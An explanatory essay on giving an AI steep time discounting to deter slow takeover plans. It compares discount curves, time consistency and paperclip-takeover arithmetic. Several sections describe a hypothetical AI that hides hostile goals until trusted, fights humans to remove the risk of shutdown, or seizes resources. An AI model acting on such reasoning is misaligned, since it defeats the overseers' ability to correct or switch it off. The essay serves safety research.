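# How to discount the future in an AI built to be impatient: the shape of the curve and the choice of clock

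## What it means to make an AI prefer sooner results, and why anyone would

Discounting means giving a result less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model how people choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum next year. Computer scientists build it into learning programs so that the programs can compare plans that produce results quickly with plans that produce them slowly. A few writers on AI safety have proposed giving a powerful AI a very steep discount, so that anything a week or a year away counts for almost nothing in its choices. They hope the AI would then not find it worthwhile to pursue slow and drastic plans, such as seizing power from humans.

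The proposal responds to a worry about patient AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of risks from advanced AI, is most concerned about a powerful system that pursues an undesirable goal over a long horizon. Such a system could behave well for months while it gathered resources and influence. The standard test case is a takeover plan, in which an AI gives up a small result now for control of vast resources later. An AI that barely values later results has little reason to accept that trade. The survey is most uncertain about whether training will produce long-horizon goals at all, and the proposal targets those goals directly.

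### How an agent weighs results over time

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, an agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. It looks for the course of action with the highest expected total, after multiplying each reward by a weight that depends on the delay:

V = D(0)·r₀ + D(1)·r₁ + D(2)·r₂ + …

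Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount function D(t) is the weight the agent gives to a result that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. If one plan gives a reward of 10 now and another gives 30 after five steps, the agent waits only if D(5) is more than a third. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so setting D(0) to 1 doesn't affect the agent's choices.

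The weights also let an agent that runs forever compare plans by their total reward. With equal weights, a plan that earns one unit of reward per step and a plan that earns two would both have an infinite expected total, so the agent could not use the totals to pick the better one.

Reinforcement learning usually uses D(t) = γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its full value and a reward two steps away for about 98%. An endless stream of one unit per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. A γ close to 1 makes an agent far-sighted, and a γ close to 0 makes it short-sighted.

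We can also express γ as a discount rate or a half-life. The discount rate is the share of a result's weight that each unit of delay removes, so γ = 0.99 means a rate of 1% per step. The half-life is the delay after which a result counts half as much as it would now. It equals ln(½)/ln(γ), which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99, between six and seven steps for γ = 0.9, and exactly one step for γ = 0.5. A rate of 5% a year gives a half-life of about 13.5 years, and a rate of 35% an hour gives a half-life of about 1.6 hours.

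### Three curves

Exponential discounting is the γ^t just described. Each further unit of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or a century from now. Economists write it δ^t and treat it as standard, more for convenience than because of any argument for it. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, recall that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

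Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a more impatient agent. The weight falls fast at first and then ever more slowly. With k = 1 and delays in days, the first day of delay removes half the weight, the second removes a third of what remains, and the hundredth removes about 1%. The half-life is 1/k, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. Economists often use this curve to describe how people actually choose. However large k is, the weights add up to infinity, so an endless steady income is worth an infinite amount to a hyperbolic agent. Lattimore and Hutter mention that raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 fixes this.

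A hard cutoff gives full weight to everything up to a limit H and none to anything after it, so D(t) = 1 when t ≤ H and 0 otherwise. The limit can be a fixed deadline, which gets closer as time passes, or the end of a rolling window, which stays the same distance ahead of the present.

In the table, the exponential curve (γ ≈ 0.933) and the hyperbolic curve (k = 0.1) both have a half-life of 10 units, and the cutoff is also at 10 units.

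| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.933 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 10 units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 units | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0 |

The exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart over short delays. But at a delay of 100 units, the hyperbolic weight is more than ninety times the exponential one, so the half-life alone is a poor guide to how an agent will treat a slow plan.

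### Pure impatience and ordinary reasons to hurry

Most of the hurry in ordinary life doesn't come from a preference about time itself. A person who can lend at 5% would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, because today's $100 will grow to $105 by then. Miller and Yampolskiy show that anyone who can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i will discount money by a factor of exactly 1/(1 + i) per period. This exponential discount appears even in someone who does not mind when the good things in life arrive.

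Risk has a similar effect. If an agent expects to survive each step with probability γ, and does not care what happens after it dies, it will weight an outcome t steps away by γ^t. The same holds when the beneficiaries might never exist. The essay *the discount rate is not zero* applies this to future generations, whose lives may deserve less weight because a catastrophe could prevent them, not because they come later.

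These are all instrumental reasons for discounting. If the later result is certain and just as large, and waiting for it causes no loss, any remaining preference for the sooner result is pure time preference.

The two kinds of discounting produce the same behaviour in many everyday choices, but they can have opposite effects in a potentially dangerous AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward at every step, while humans may switch it off at every step with probability p. This risk acts as extra discounting, lowering the effective weight per step from γ to γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, a future under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward to the AI, compared with 100 without the risk. But the AI can remove this extra discount by getting rid of the humans' off-switch. A successful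 takeover is worth 99 steps' reward minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so the AI gains from fighting if that loss is below about 49 steps' reward.

The safety proposal needs pure time preference, because an AI that hurries for fear of being switched off has a motive to prevent the shutdown. A purely impatient AI has no such outside threat to remove, and lowering its discount factor γ makes takeover less attractive. In the same model, with a 1% risk of shutdown and no penalty for takeover, fighting is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.91. At γ = 0.5, the AI does not fight even when it faces a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. These thresholds make the idea look somewhat better than it is. Takeover always succeeds in the model, but it wins the AI only the income it already had, and a larger reward would tempt a less patient agent. Even so, a lower γ clearly makes the AI less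 inclined to fight.

### Whether pure discounting is justified

That puts the proposal at odds with an old objection to pure time preference, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, raised in his essay *Against Discount Rates*. He accepted discounting for inflation, lost investment opportunities and the chance of disaster. But he rejected the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 matters 5% more, in itself, than clean water for a similar family in 2009. He saw this as plain discrimination.

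Compounding makes discounting look worse. At 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today counts for as much as sparing 168 people a century from now. Applied backwards, the same rate would justify burning more than 1.2 billion people alive today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. Yudkowsky also warned AI builders against cutting off their system's planning at a thousand years to keep the mathematics manageable, because such a system would have no reason to avoid an action that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001.

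People do lend and borrow at such rates, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's objection to impatience. Market interest also reflects risk and the returns on investment, which he had already set aside.

Advocates of an impatient AI can accept the moral argument that later results matter as much as sooner ones. They give later results less weight to change what the AI does, much as a firm can fit a speed limiter to a lorry without having a view on the best time for it to arrive. In the earliest statement of the proposal, a February 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, the steep discount is only for prototypes, and finished systems are meant to value the future roughly as people do.

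Yudkowsky's galaxy example is harder to set aside, because it is also a practical problem. An AI that ignores next week has no reason to avoid harm that falls next week. A commenter on aphyer's *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* (2021), the other post that sets out the proposal, wrote that the AI would accept a plan that yields a few paperclips immediately and destroys the universe tomorrow. Steep discounting weakens the motive for both long-range scheming and long-range care, so its advocates have to bet that the scheming is the bigger danger.

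### What the proposal's authors want from it

Both posts use a standard example from discussions of AI risk, the paperclip maximiser, which is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2019 version, this AI could make a ten-minute phone call that would set off a scheme to take over the world and turn it into paperclips. The scheme would take about half a year. If the AI's half-life is short enough, it values octillions of paperclips in six months less than the handful it could make in those ten minutes instead, so it doesn't make the call. The author guessed that a takeover wouldn't appeal to the AI if it took more than about a hundred half-lives.

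Developers could then study an advanced prototype without the world's safety depending on its good behaviour. They could start with the shortest half-life and lengthen it step by step as they grew confident that they had taught the AI not to kill anyone.

The post by aphyer, who disclaims any expertise in the field, starts from a difficulty with testing. Suppose developers give an AI the chance to steal some resources and make 10 extra paperclips, in a way that their safeguards ought to prevent, and the AI does not try. The developers cannot tell whether the safeguards stopped the AI or it is waiting, because a patient and hostile AI would not try either. Stealing would get it shut down, while good behaviour would earn it trust that it could use to convert the whole Earth into paperclips next week.

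So aphyer would run the test on an AI with a discount rate of 35% an hour. At that rate, a planet's worth of paperclips a week (168 hours) away counts for less than a thousandth of one paperclip now, so the AI takes the ten paperclips and reveals its goal.

The 2019 author wants impatience to keep a prototype from doing serious harm. aphyer expects it to leave the AI just as hostile but remove its reason to hide, so developers can learn whether their safeguards hold against a system that is really trying to beat them. How much they learn depends on how capable that system is, and aphyer warns that an AI that cares only about the next few hours may decide that modelling its programmers or improving its own reasoning is a waste of processing power, and so never become intelligent enough to make the test worth running. Saklakov raises the same problem more generally, noting that the short-sighted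 agent is less worrying but may also be ineffective at long tasks. None of this works unless developers can choose what the AI values. aphyer lists failing to do so as a main risk, but adds that most goals developers could successfully impose would lead an AI to conceal its aims and then take over, so an impatient goal would still be progress.

Nobody has built a research programme on these two posts, but more recent work uses similar reasoning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that companies should train their systems, whatever their ultimate goals, to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, so that they prefer a modest offer of cooperation to a gamble on takeover. aphyer had already suggested combining something similar with the steep discount, by making each paperclip worth half as much as the one before.

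*MONA* (2025), a method for training agents to optimise over only a short horizon, is closer still. The paper describes the choice of horizon as a trade-off between safety and performance, and says the method offers no guarantees. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can still stumble into the first steps of a long exploit if those steps earn reward in the short run. A discounting agent has the same weakness, because impatience removes the reward for waiting but does not deter a harmful act that is rewarded immediately.

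### Curve and clock

Anyone building such an AI would have to settle two things that the posts mostly take for granted. The first is the shape of the discount curve. The 2019 author writes of half-lives and exponential decay. aphyer argues for an exponential curve, on the grounds that an AI able to rewrite itself would keep an exponential discount but discard a hyperbolic one. Neither considers a hard cutoff, the only one of these shapes that makes a late enough prize worth exactly nothing, however large it is.

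The other is what counts as delay. Both authors measure it in seconds, hours and weeks, which is wall-clock time, the physical time of the world outside the AI. In reinforcement learning, γ is applied once per environment step, which is one round of observing and acting, however long it lasts. At one step per second, γ = 0.99 gives a half-life of just over a minute. At one step per day, it gives about ten weeks, which might be long enough for a takeover. A designer could also use a compute clock, which measures delay by the number of operations the AI has carried out, so an hour on fast hardware would count as a longer delay than an hour on slow hardware.

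## When an agent's later choices undo its earlier plans

A discount curve determines how an AI ranks its options today, but the AI may rank them differently when it looks at them again from a later date. If an impatient AI turns down a takeover plan on Monday, its developers need to know whether it will still turn it down on Tuesday.

An agent is time-consistent if its later selves, meaning the same agent at later times with the preferences it has then, still want to carry out its earlier plan when they have learned nothing unexpected. Someone who cancels a picnic because of unexpected rain can still be time-consistent, because they are responding to new information. An inconsistent agent changes its plan even when everything happens as it foresaw.

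### A preference that reverses overnight

Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate this with the hyperbolic curve D(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday, an agent knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8. The 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for it. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and worth the full 16, while the 30 is still a day away and worth only 15, so the agent takes the 16.

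The reversal happens because each further day of delay reduces a prize's weight by a smaller proportion. On Monday, Wednesday's weight is two-thirds of Tuesday's, but on Tuesday it is only half. Waiting is worthwhile when that ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53, so the agent plans on Monday to wait and changes its mind on Tuesday. With the earlier prize fixed at 16, this happens only if the later prize is between 24 and 32. If the later prize were above that range, the agent would choose to wait on both days, and if it were below, on neither.

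Many people choose the same way. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. Suppose an agent must choose between X on Tuesday and Y on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers X if γX > γ²Y. Dividing by γ gives X > γY, which is the test it will apply on Tuesday. Take X = 16 and Y = 30. With γ = 0.6, the agent prefers Y on both days (the discounted values are 10.8 against 9.6 on Monday, then 18 against 16 on Tuesday). With γ = 0.5, it prefers X on both days (8 against 7.5, then 16 against 15).

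Steep discounting therefore doesn't cause reversals. The agent with γ = 0.5 discounts tomorrow exactly as much as the hyperbolic agent does, and the day after even more, yet it never goes back on a plan. This helps anyone who wants a very impatient AI that behaves predictably.

### Sliding and anchored schedules

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent uses a sliding schedule. Its weights depend on the delay from the present, and it reapplies them every day. An agent with an anchored schedule assigns a weight to each date once and keeps it as time passes.

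In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz illustrated this distinction by imagining that he was looking forward to drinking a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he cares about the date because of how far away it is, the weight he gives it will probably rise as it approaches, but if he cares about it because it is his birthday, the weight will stay the same.

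The table applies both schedules to the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday.

| Schedule | Monday's weights for Tuesday and Wednesday | Tuesday's weights for Tuesday and Wednesday | Choice on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, sliding | 1/2, 1/3 | 1, 1/2 | 16 now |
| Hyperbolic, anchored on Monday | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3 | 30 tomorrow |
| Exponential (γ = 0.6), sliding | 0.6, 0.36 | 1, 0.6 | 30 tomorrow |
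| Exponential (γ = 0.6), anchored on Monday | 0.6, 0.36 | 0.6, 0.36 | 30 tomorrow |

Both hyperbolic agents start with the same curve and the same plan, but only the anchored one carries the plan out. For the exponential agents, the schedule makes no difference because sliding the curve multiplies both weights by the same number.

### Which schedules are consistent

The table illustrates a general rule, which Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, proved for agents that act in steps. Write w₁(t) for the weight that the agent gives at the start to a reward on date t, and wₖ(t) for the weight that it gives to the same reward at a later time k. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

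wₖ(t) = αₖ · w₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

For an agent to keep to its earlier plans, the discount weights it uses at each later time must be a rescaling of its first weights. Rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans, so it still prefers the plan it chose first.

For the other half of the proof, Lattimore and Hutter show how to construct a choice that makes an agent reverse its preference if its later weights are not a rescaling of its earlier ones. On Monday, the sliding hyperbolic agent gives Wednesday 2/3 as much weight as Tuesday, but on Tuesday it gives Wednesday only 1/2 as much. The midpoint of those ratios is 7/12, so the choice is between a reward of 7 on Tuesday and a reward of 12 on Wednesday. On Monday the agent prefers the 12 (4 against 3.5), and on Tuesday it prefers the 7 (7 against 6). The same method works whenever an agent's relative weighting of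 two dates changes over time.

The theorem covers every environment the agent might face. An inconsistent agent would reverse its plans in at least one of them, but it may go a long time without meeting a choice that makes it do so. A test in which an AI sticks to its plans is therefore weak evidence that its discount weights are consistent.

Strotz's best-known result follows in a few lines. Under a sliding schedule, a result that is t + 1 days away has the weight D(t + 1) today and D(t) tomorrow. If the agent is consistent, tomorrow's weights are a rescaling of today's, so there is a single number α for which

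D(t) = α · D(t + 1) for every t.

At t = 0 this gives 1 = α · D(1), so α is 1/D(1). If we write γ for D(1), the equation becomes D(t + 1) = γ · D(t). Then D(2) = γ², D(3) = γ³, and in general D(t) = γ^t, so exponential discounting is the only consistent sliding schedule.

Strotz modeled, in continuous time, a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and keeps reconsidering the plan. He found that the person still chooses the original plan only if the discount function always falls at the same proportional rate. He called this the "harmony case" and doubted that people are born with such preferences. He supposed that most start out overvaluing the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to plan consistently.

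By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, any discount curve is time-consistent if the agent anchors it to dates, as with a fixed deadline. If the schedule slides, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Writers often have sliding schedules in mind but leave out that condition, and say simply that only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Skalse and Abate (2025) put it almost in those words in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* says that every other curve is inconsistent.

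Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the same correction for economists. He takes the curve 1/(1 + 0.1t), with t in years, and calculates the discount rate for each year, which falls from 10% to about 7% by the sixth year. A person who ties each rate to a particular calendar year never reverses a plan, but one who always applies 10% to the coming year does. Rasmusen calls the first case exponential discounting "with a hyperbolic shape", because he uses "exponential" for any schedule of rates tied to calendar dates. This usage is unusual and may add to the confusion about hyperbolic discounting.

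A serious drawback of anchoring is that it can make an impatient AI more patient over time. Suppose developers anchor the curve 1/(1 + t), with t in days, to the day they switch the system on. At first its half-life is one day, and a prize 90 days away has about 1% of its full weight. As time passes, the AI moves into the flatter part of the curve. After 100 days its half-life is 101 days, and a prize 90 days further on counts for 53% as much as one available immediately. The AI is then patient enough for a slow takeover, even though it has kept to its original preferences.

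Lattimore and Hutter consider growing patience an advantage. In one of their examples, an anchored schedule has weights t^(−β), where t counts steps from the agent's start and β is above 1. This agent looks further ahead as it ages, which gives it more reason to explore, since it will value what it learns for longer. The safety proposal instead needs an agent that stays impatient. Only an exponential agent is both consistent and equally impatient throughout its life, with the same half-life at every age. This claim is more accurate than the slogan and a better argument for the exponential curve.

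Experiments on people also show that a discount curve measured on one day is weak evidence of consistency over time. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) tested separately whether people's choices changed between dates and whether their preferences on a single day were stationary. Preferences are stationary if moving both rewards equally far into the future leaves the choice between them unchanged, as it does under exponential discounting. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so their reversals must have come from preferences that shifted between dates, not from a flattening curve. Developers who estimate an AI's discount curve from one round of choices would likewise need to repeat the test later to check whether the AI is consistent.

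### What an inconsistent agent does

When an agent's later preferences conflict with its earlier ones, its behaviour depends on whether it knows that it will change its mind, as well as on its discount weights.

At each moment, a naive agent works out the best plan by its current discount weights and takes the first step, assuming that it will take the rest. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 one step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and going home is worth 0, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home, having paid for a membership it doesn't use.

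Naive agents also procrastinate. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who plays video games today and sincerely intends to clean the room tomorrow, then makes the same choice the next day. In the extreme case, an agent with a rolling window can put off a reward forever.

A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and plans around them. In the gym example, it knows it won't exercise, so it goes straight home and saves the fee. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which in effect anchors its schedule by keeping to the weights it had at the start. This agent buys the membership and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three agents behave the same way.

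For the sophisticated agent, planning becomes a game against its own future selves. In a small example from Lattimore and Hutter, two selves each make one choice. The first self can take an immediate reward of 4, which ends the game, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, the second self chooses between an immediate reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1.

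| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice to make |
| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would most like to go on and then wait, for a value of 9. A naive agent goes on, expecting to wait later. But the second self prefers to take the 3, which leaves the first self with a value of only 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice, sees that it won't get the 9, and stops at once for 8.

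Game theorists call the result of this reasoning a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It specifies a choice for every situation that could arise, such that no self could do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own choice. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists for any discount weights, even when the agent lives forever, provided it has finitely many actions and observations and rewards in the far future don't matter too much.

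There may be several equilibria, though, and they can be worth different amounts to the same self. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how the selves would settle on one, and they count this as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights. They also construct a case where no single set of weights would reproduce the sophisticated agent's behavior. Someone who watched such an AI and tried to infer its discount curve, assuming it followed one consistently, might find none that fit.

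The agent may also try to take the choice away from its later self. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, the 30 is worth 10 to the agent on Monday and the 16 only 8, so an agent that knows it will take the 16 on Tuesday should be willing to give up as much as 2 units of Monday's value to make sure it waits. Strotz called this strategy precommitment and found many examples of it, from Christmas savings clubs to his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want or be able to do later, so they also value keeping their options open. An AI might also be able to rewrite its own preferences.

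### When the weights are nearly consistent

Real software rounds its numbers and looks only a limited distance ahead, so even an exponential agent won't have perfectly consistent weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small inconsistencies can do only limited damage. They measure the damage as regret, which is how much the first self loses, by its own weights, when each later self follows its own best plan instead of the first self's.

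With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁

where Δₖ is the total difference between the weights at time k and the weights at time k + 1, added up over all the dates still to come. The sum stops at a time t when the rewards still ahead are worth at most ε to the first self. An agent with an anchored schedule has no differences to add up.

Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.99 but can only compute N steps ahead and ignores everything further off. With N = 1,000, the bound on its regret is about 0.004, while an endless stream of maximum rewards is worth 100. With N = 100, the bound rises to about 23. Ignoring later rewards is harmless only if their weights are already close to zero. In general the bound can't be much tighter, because Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret nearly reaches it.

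Regret measures only what the agent loses. If an AI is almost indifferent between a safe plan and a dangerous one, a rounding error could make it switch to the dangerous one with almost no regret. The theorem shows that small errors won't ruin the AI's performance by its own standards. Developers would want a much stronger guarantee near the point where takeover starts to look worthwhile to the AI.

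### Whether inconsistency is irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options from best to worst and picks the one it ranks highest. A time-inconsistent agent does this at every moment. It disagrees with its earlier and later selves, but two people can disagree without either being irrational, and Miller and Yampolskiy think the same holds for one agent at two times. Strotz had taken a similar view, but added that a rational person should foresee the conflict and plan for it. By that standard, the naive agent is irrational but the sophisticated one is not.

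Yudkowsky takes a harsher view, that any discount curve other than the exponential forces an agent into conflict with its future selves. In his example, your 2008 self pays a dollar to make sure you get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010. Your 2009 self then pays another dollar to switch back to B, which leaves you where you started but two dollars poorer.

A commenter on the essay replied that selves with different goals don't have to be at war. They can strike bargains, or make commitments that a third party enforces, as different people do. The commenter also pointed out that the 2008 self should expect the 2009 self to switch back, and so shouldn't pay the first dollar.

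The commenter has the stronger argument, because only a naive agent pays both dollars. But an agent that foresees its later choices can still lose out when its earlier and later selves disagree. In Lattimore and Hutter's game, the sophisticated agent has to settle for 8, though its first self could have had 9 if its later self had cooperated.

Consistency is also a weak test of good sense. In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), the philosopher Abelard Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. The weight Garfield gives a pain depends on its date and not on how far away it is, so he never reverses himself. Yet most people would find his preference stranger than ordinary impatience. Podgorski distinguishes the requirement that someone's attitudes fit together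 from the requirement that they have good reasons for them, and Garfield can meet the first while failing the second.

Developers have a reason to prefer consistent weights even if this dispute stays unresolved. Miller and Yampolskiy defend the rationality of inconsistent agents, but they still urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can. Aligning an AI with human values is already hard, and a time-inconsistent AI is not even aligned with its own future self.

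## How strongly exponential and hyperbolic discounting deter a slow takeover

An AI whose preferences never reverse may still want to take over the whole time it runs. Whether it does depends on how much it would gain and how long it would have to wait. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* uses extreme values for both in its paperclip test. The AI can steal enough to make 10 paperclips now and be switched off, or wait a week and turn the whole Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips.

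### A planet's worth of paperclips in a week

At a discount rate of 35% an hour, each hour of delay multiplies a result's weight by 0.65. The takeover takes a week, or 168 hours, so its weight is 0.65¹⁶⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³². The 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips it would produce are therefore worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip to the AI. The AI takes the 10 paperclips instead, because it values them about 45,000 times as much.

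That margin is smaller than it sounds, because every hour the AI cuts from the takeover makes the prize worth about 50% more. If the takeover needs less than about 143 hours (just under six days), the AI prefers it to the 10 paperclips. aphyer saw this problem and suggested raising the discount rate. To deter a one-day takeover, the rate must exceed 92% an hour, which means a half-life of about 16 minutes.

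Suppose the AI has a hyperbolic curve that gives the same weight as the exponential one after an hour. This requires 1/(1 + k) = 0.65, so k is about 0.54. After a week, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.54 × 168), or about 0.011. The takeover is then worth nearly 7 × 10²⁵ paperclips, so the AI waits for it. It would wait for any takeover that took less than about 10²⁷ hours, which is roughly nine trillion times the age of the universe.

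| Length of takeover | Value under exponential discounting (paperclips now) | Value under hyperbolic discounting (paperclips now) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 days | 210,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 days | 0.0002 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 10⁻¹⁰⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Raising k enough for the hyperbolic curve to deter the week-long takeover would shorten the half-life to about 10⁻²¹ seconds. An AI that impatient would rather make one paperclip now than a billion billion of them a second later, so it couldn't do any useful work.

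aphyer's comparison leaves out the paperclips that the AI could make honestly if it behaved, and these can spoil the test. An AI that makes c paperclips an hour, and expects to go on doing so, values that work at c/0.35. If it makes more than 3.5 an hour, the honest work is worth more than the 10 stolen paperclips, so the AI leaves them alone to avoid being switched off. Its good behaviour would then tell the developers nothing about their safeguards. The bait has to be worth more than everything the AI expects to earn by behaving, though with such a short half-life that means little more than its next few hours of work.

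### How the necessary wait grows with the prize

Let R be the size of the later prize divided by the size of what the AI can have now, and let T be the wait. The AI turns the prize down when R × D(T) is less than 1. With a half-life of h, the exponential weight is 2^(−T/h) and the hyperbolic weight is 1/(1 + T/h). Solving for T gives the wait at which the AI is indifferent:

exponential: T = h × log₂ R

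hyperbolic: T = h × (R − 1)

A long enough wait deters the AI from a slow takeover. Under exponential discounting, the wait needed to deter it grows with the logarithm of the prize, while under hyperbolic discounting it grows in proportion to the prize. If the prize becomes a thousand times larger, the exponential wait increases by about ten half-lives and the hyperbolic wait becomes about a thousand times longer.

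| Prize compared with the immediate reward | Exponential wait (half-lives) | Hyperbolic wait (half-lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 999 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 999,999 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ times (the paperclip example) | 89 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10³⁰ times | 100 | 10³⁰ |

A hyperbolic AI with a half-life of an hour would turn down a scheme that took a day to yield ten times as much as it could get immediately. So it can look safely impatient in tests with modest stakes and still be willing to wait years to take over the world.

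The last row of the table is the estimate from *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, the 2019 post by EulersApprentice that first set out the proposal. The post starts from the Earth's mass of 6 × 10²⁷ grams and adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed. That gives a prize of roughly 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰, so an AI that discounts exponentially should turn down any takeover that needs more than 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one second, that means any takeover that takes longer than 100 seconds.

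The estimate is rough, but errors in the size of the prize matter far less than errors in the length of the takeover. If the prize were a million times larger, the delay needed to deter the AI would rise to only 120 half-lives. But suppose developers expect a takeover to need at least six months and set the half-life at 1.8 days, so that six months is about 100 half-lives. If the AI finds a way to do it in three months, the discounted prize is worth almost 10¹⁵ times the immediate reward. Developers would therefore have to know how quickly a system that may plan better than they do could take over, and running the AI on faster hardware could shorten that time further.

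Capping the total value the AI places on paperclips makes the choice of curve much less important. In aphyer's variant, the first paperclip is worth 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, so no number of paperclips is worth more than 2. Ten paperclips now are worth 1.998. Converting the entire universe one minute from now is worth 1.986 at the same 35% an hour, so the AI takes the ten. It would turn down any takeover that needed more than about eight seconds, or about seven with hyperbolic discounting, because the universe is worth only 0.1% more than ten paperclips before discounting.

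The same comparison holds after the AI has made a thousand paperclips, since the next ten always contain 99.9% of the remaining value. This variant is much more robust than steep discounting alone, but it requires developers to control how the AI values quantities as well as time.

### An AI that humans might switch off

The paperclip AI wants more than it has, while the AI in Saklakov's model only wants to keep its income of one unit of reward per step. If p is the chance at each step that humans switch it off, fighting is worthwhile when its one-off cost C is below

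C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of an endless income that starts on the next step, after the takeover. The second is the value of continuing under human control, with the risk of shutdown. Saklakov works through three cases.

| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Value after takeover | Value under human control | Break-even cost C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 | 50.25 | 48.75 |
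| 0.9 | 10% | 9 | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

Saklakov changes the shutdown risk along with γ, which hides some of the effect of patience. If we hold the risk at 10%, the break-even cost falls from about 90 steps' reward at γ = 0.99 to 3.74 at γ = 0.9 and −0.82 at γ = 0.5. A negative value means the AI would be worse off fighting even if the cost were zero.

With a free takeover, Saklakov's threshold for γ is (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p) and is never below ½. So in this model, an AI with a half-life of one step or less (γ ≤ ½) never gains by fighting, however likely humans are to switch it off. The AI misses one step's reward while it fights, and at γ = ½ all its later rewards together are worth no more than the one it missed.

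The AI's impatience also affects what the humans do. Saklakov argues that humans who know the AI would gain by fighting have a reason to switch it off first, which gives the AI more reason to strike early. If they know it would lose, each side can safely leave the other alone.

These results depend most on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds, which makes patient AIs look more dangerous than they are. If a takeover succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt ends in shutdown, then the AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk attempts a takeover only if 99q − C is more than 50.25. Even if C were zero, it would need about a 51% chance of success.

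The assumption that takeover leaves the AI's income unchanged has the opposite effect. Suppose instead that a takeover takes n steps, during which the AI earns nothing, and then multiplies its income by M. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% shutdown risk, a one-step takeover is worthwhile for this short-sighted AI if M is above 1.33, an increase in income of just over a third. A ten-step takeover needs an M of about 680, and a hundred-step takeover needs almost 10³⁰. As in the paperclip example, the delay is the main deterrent for an ambitious AI.

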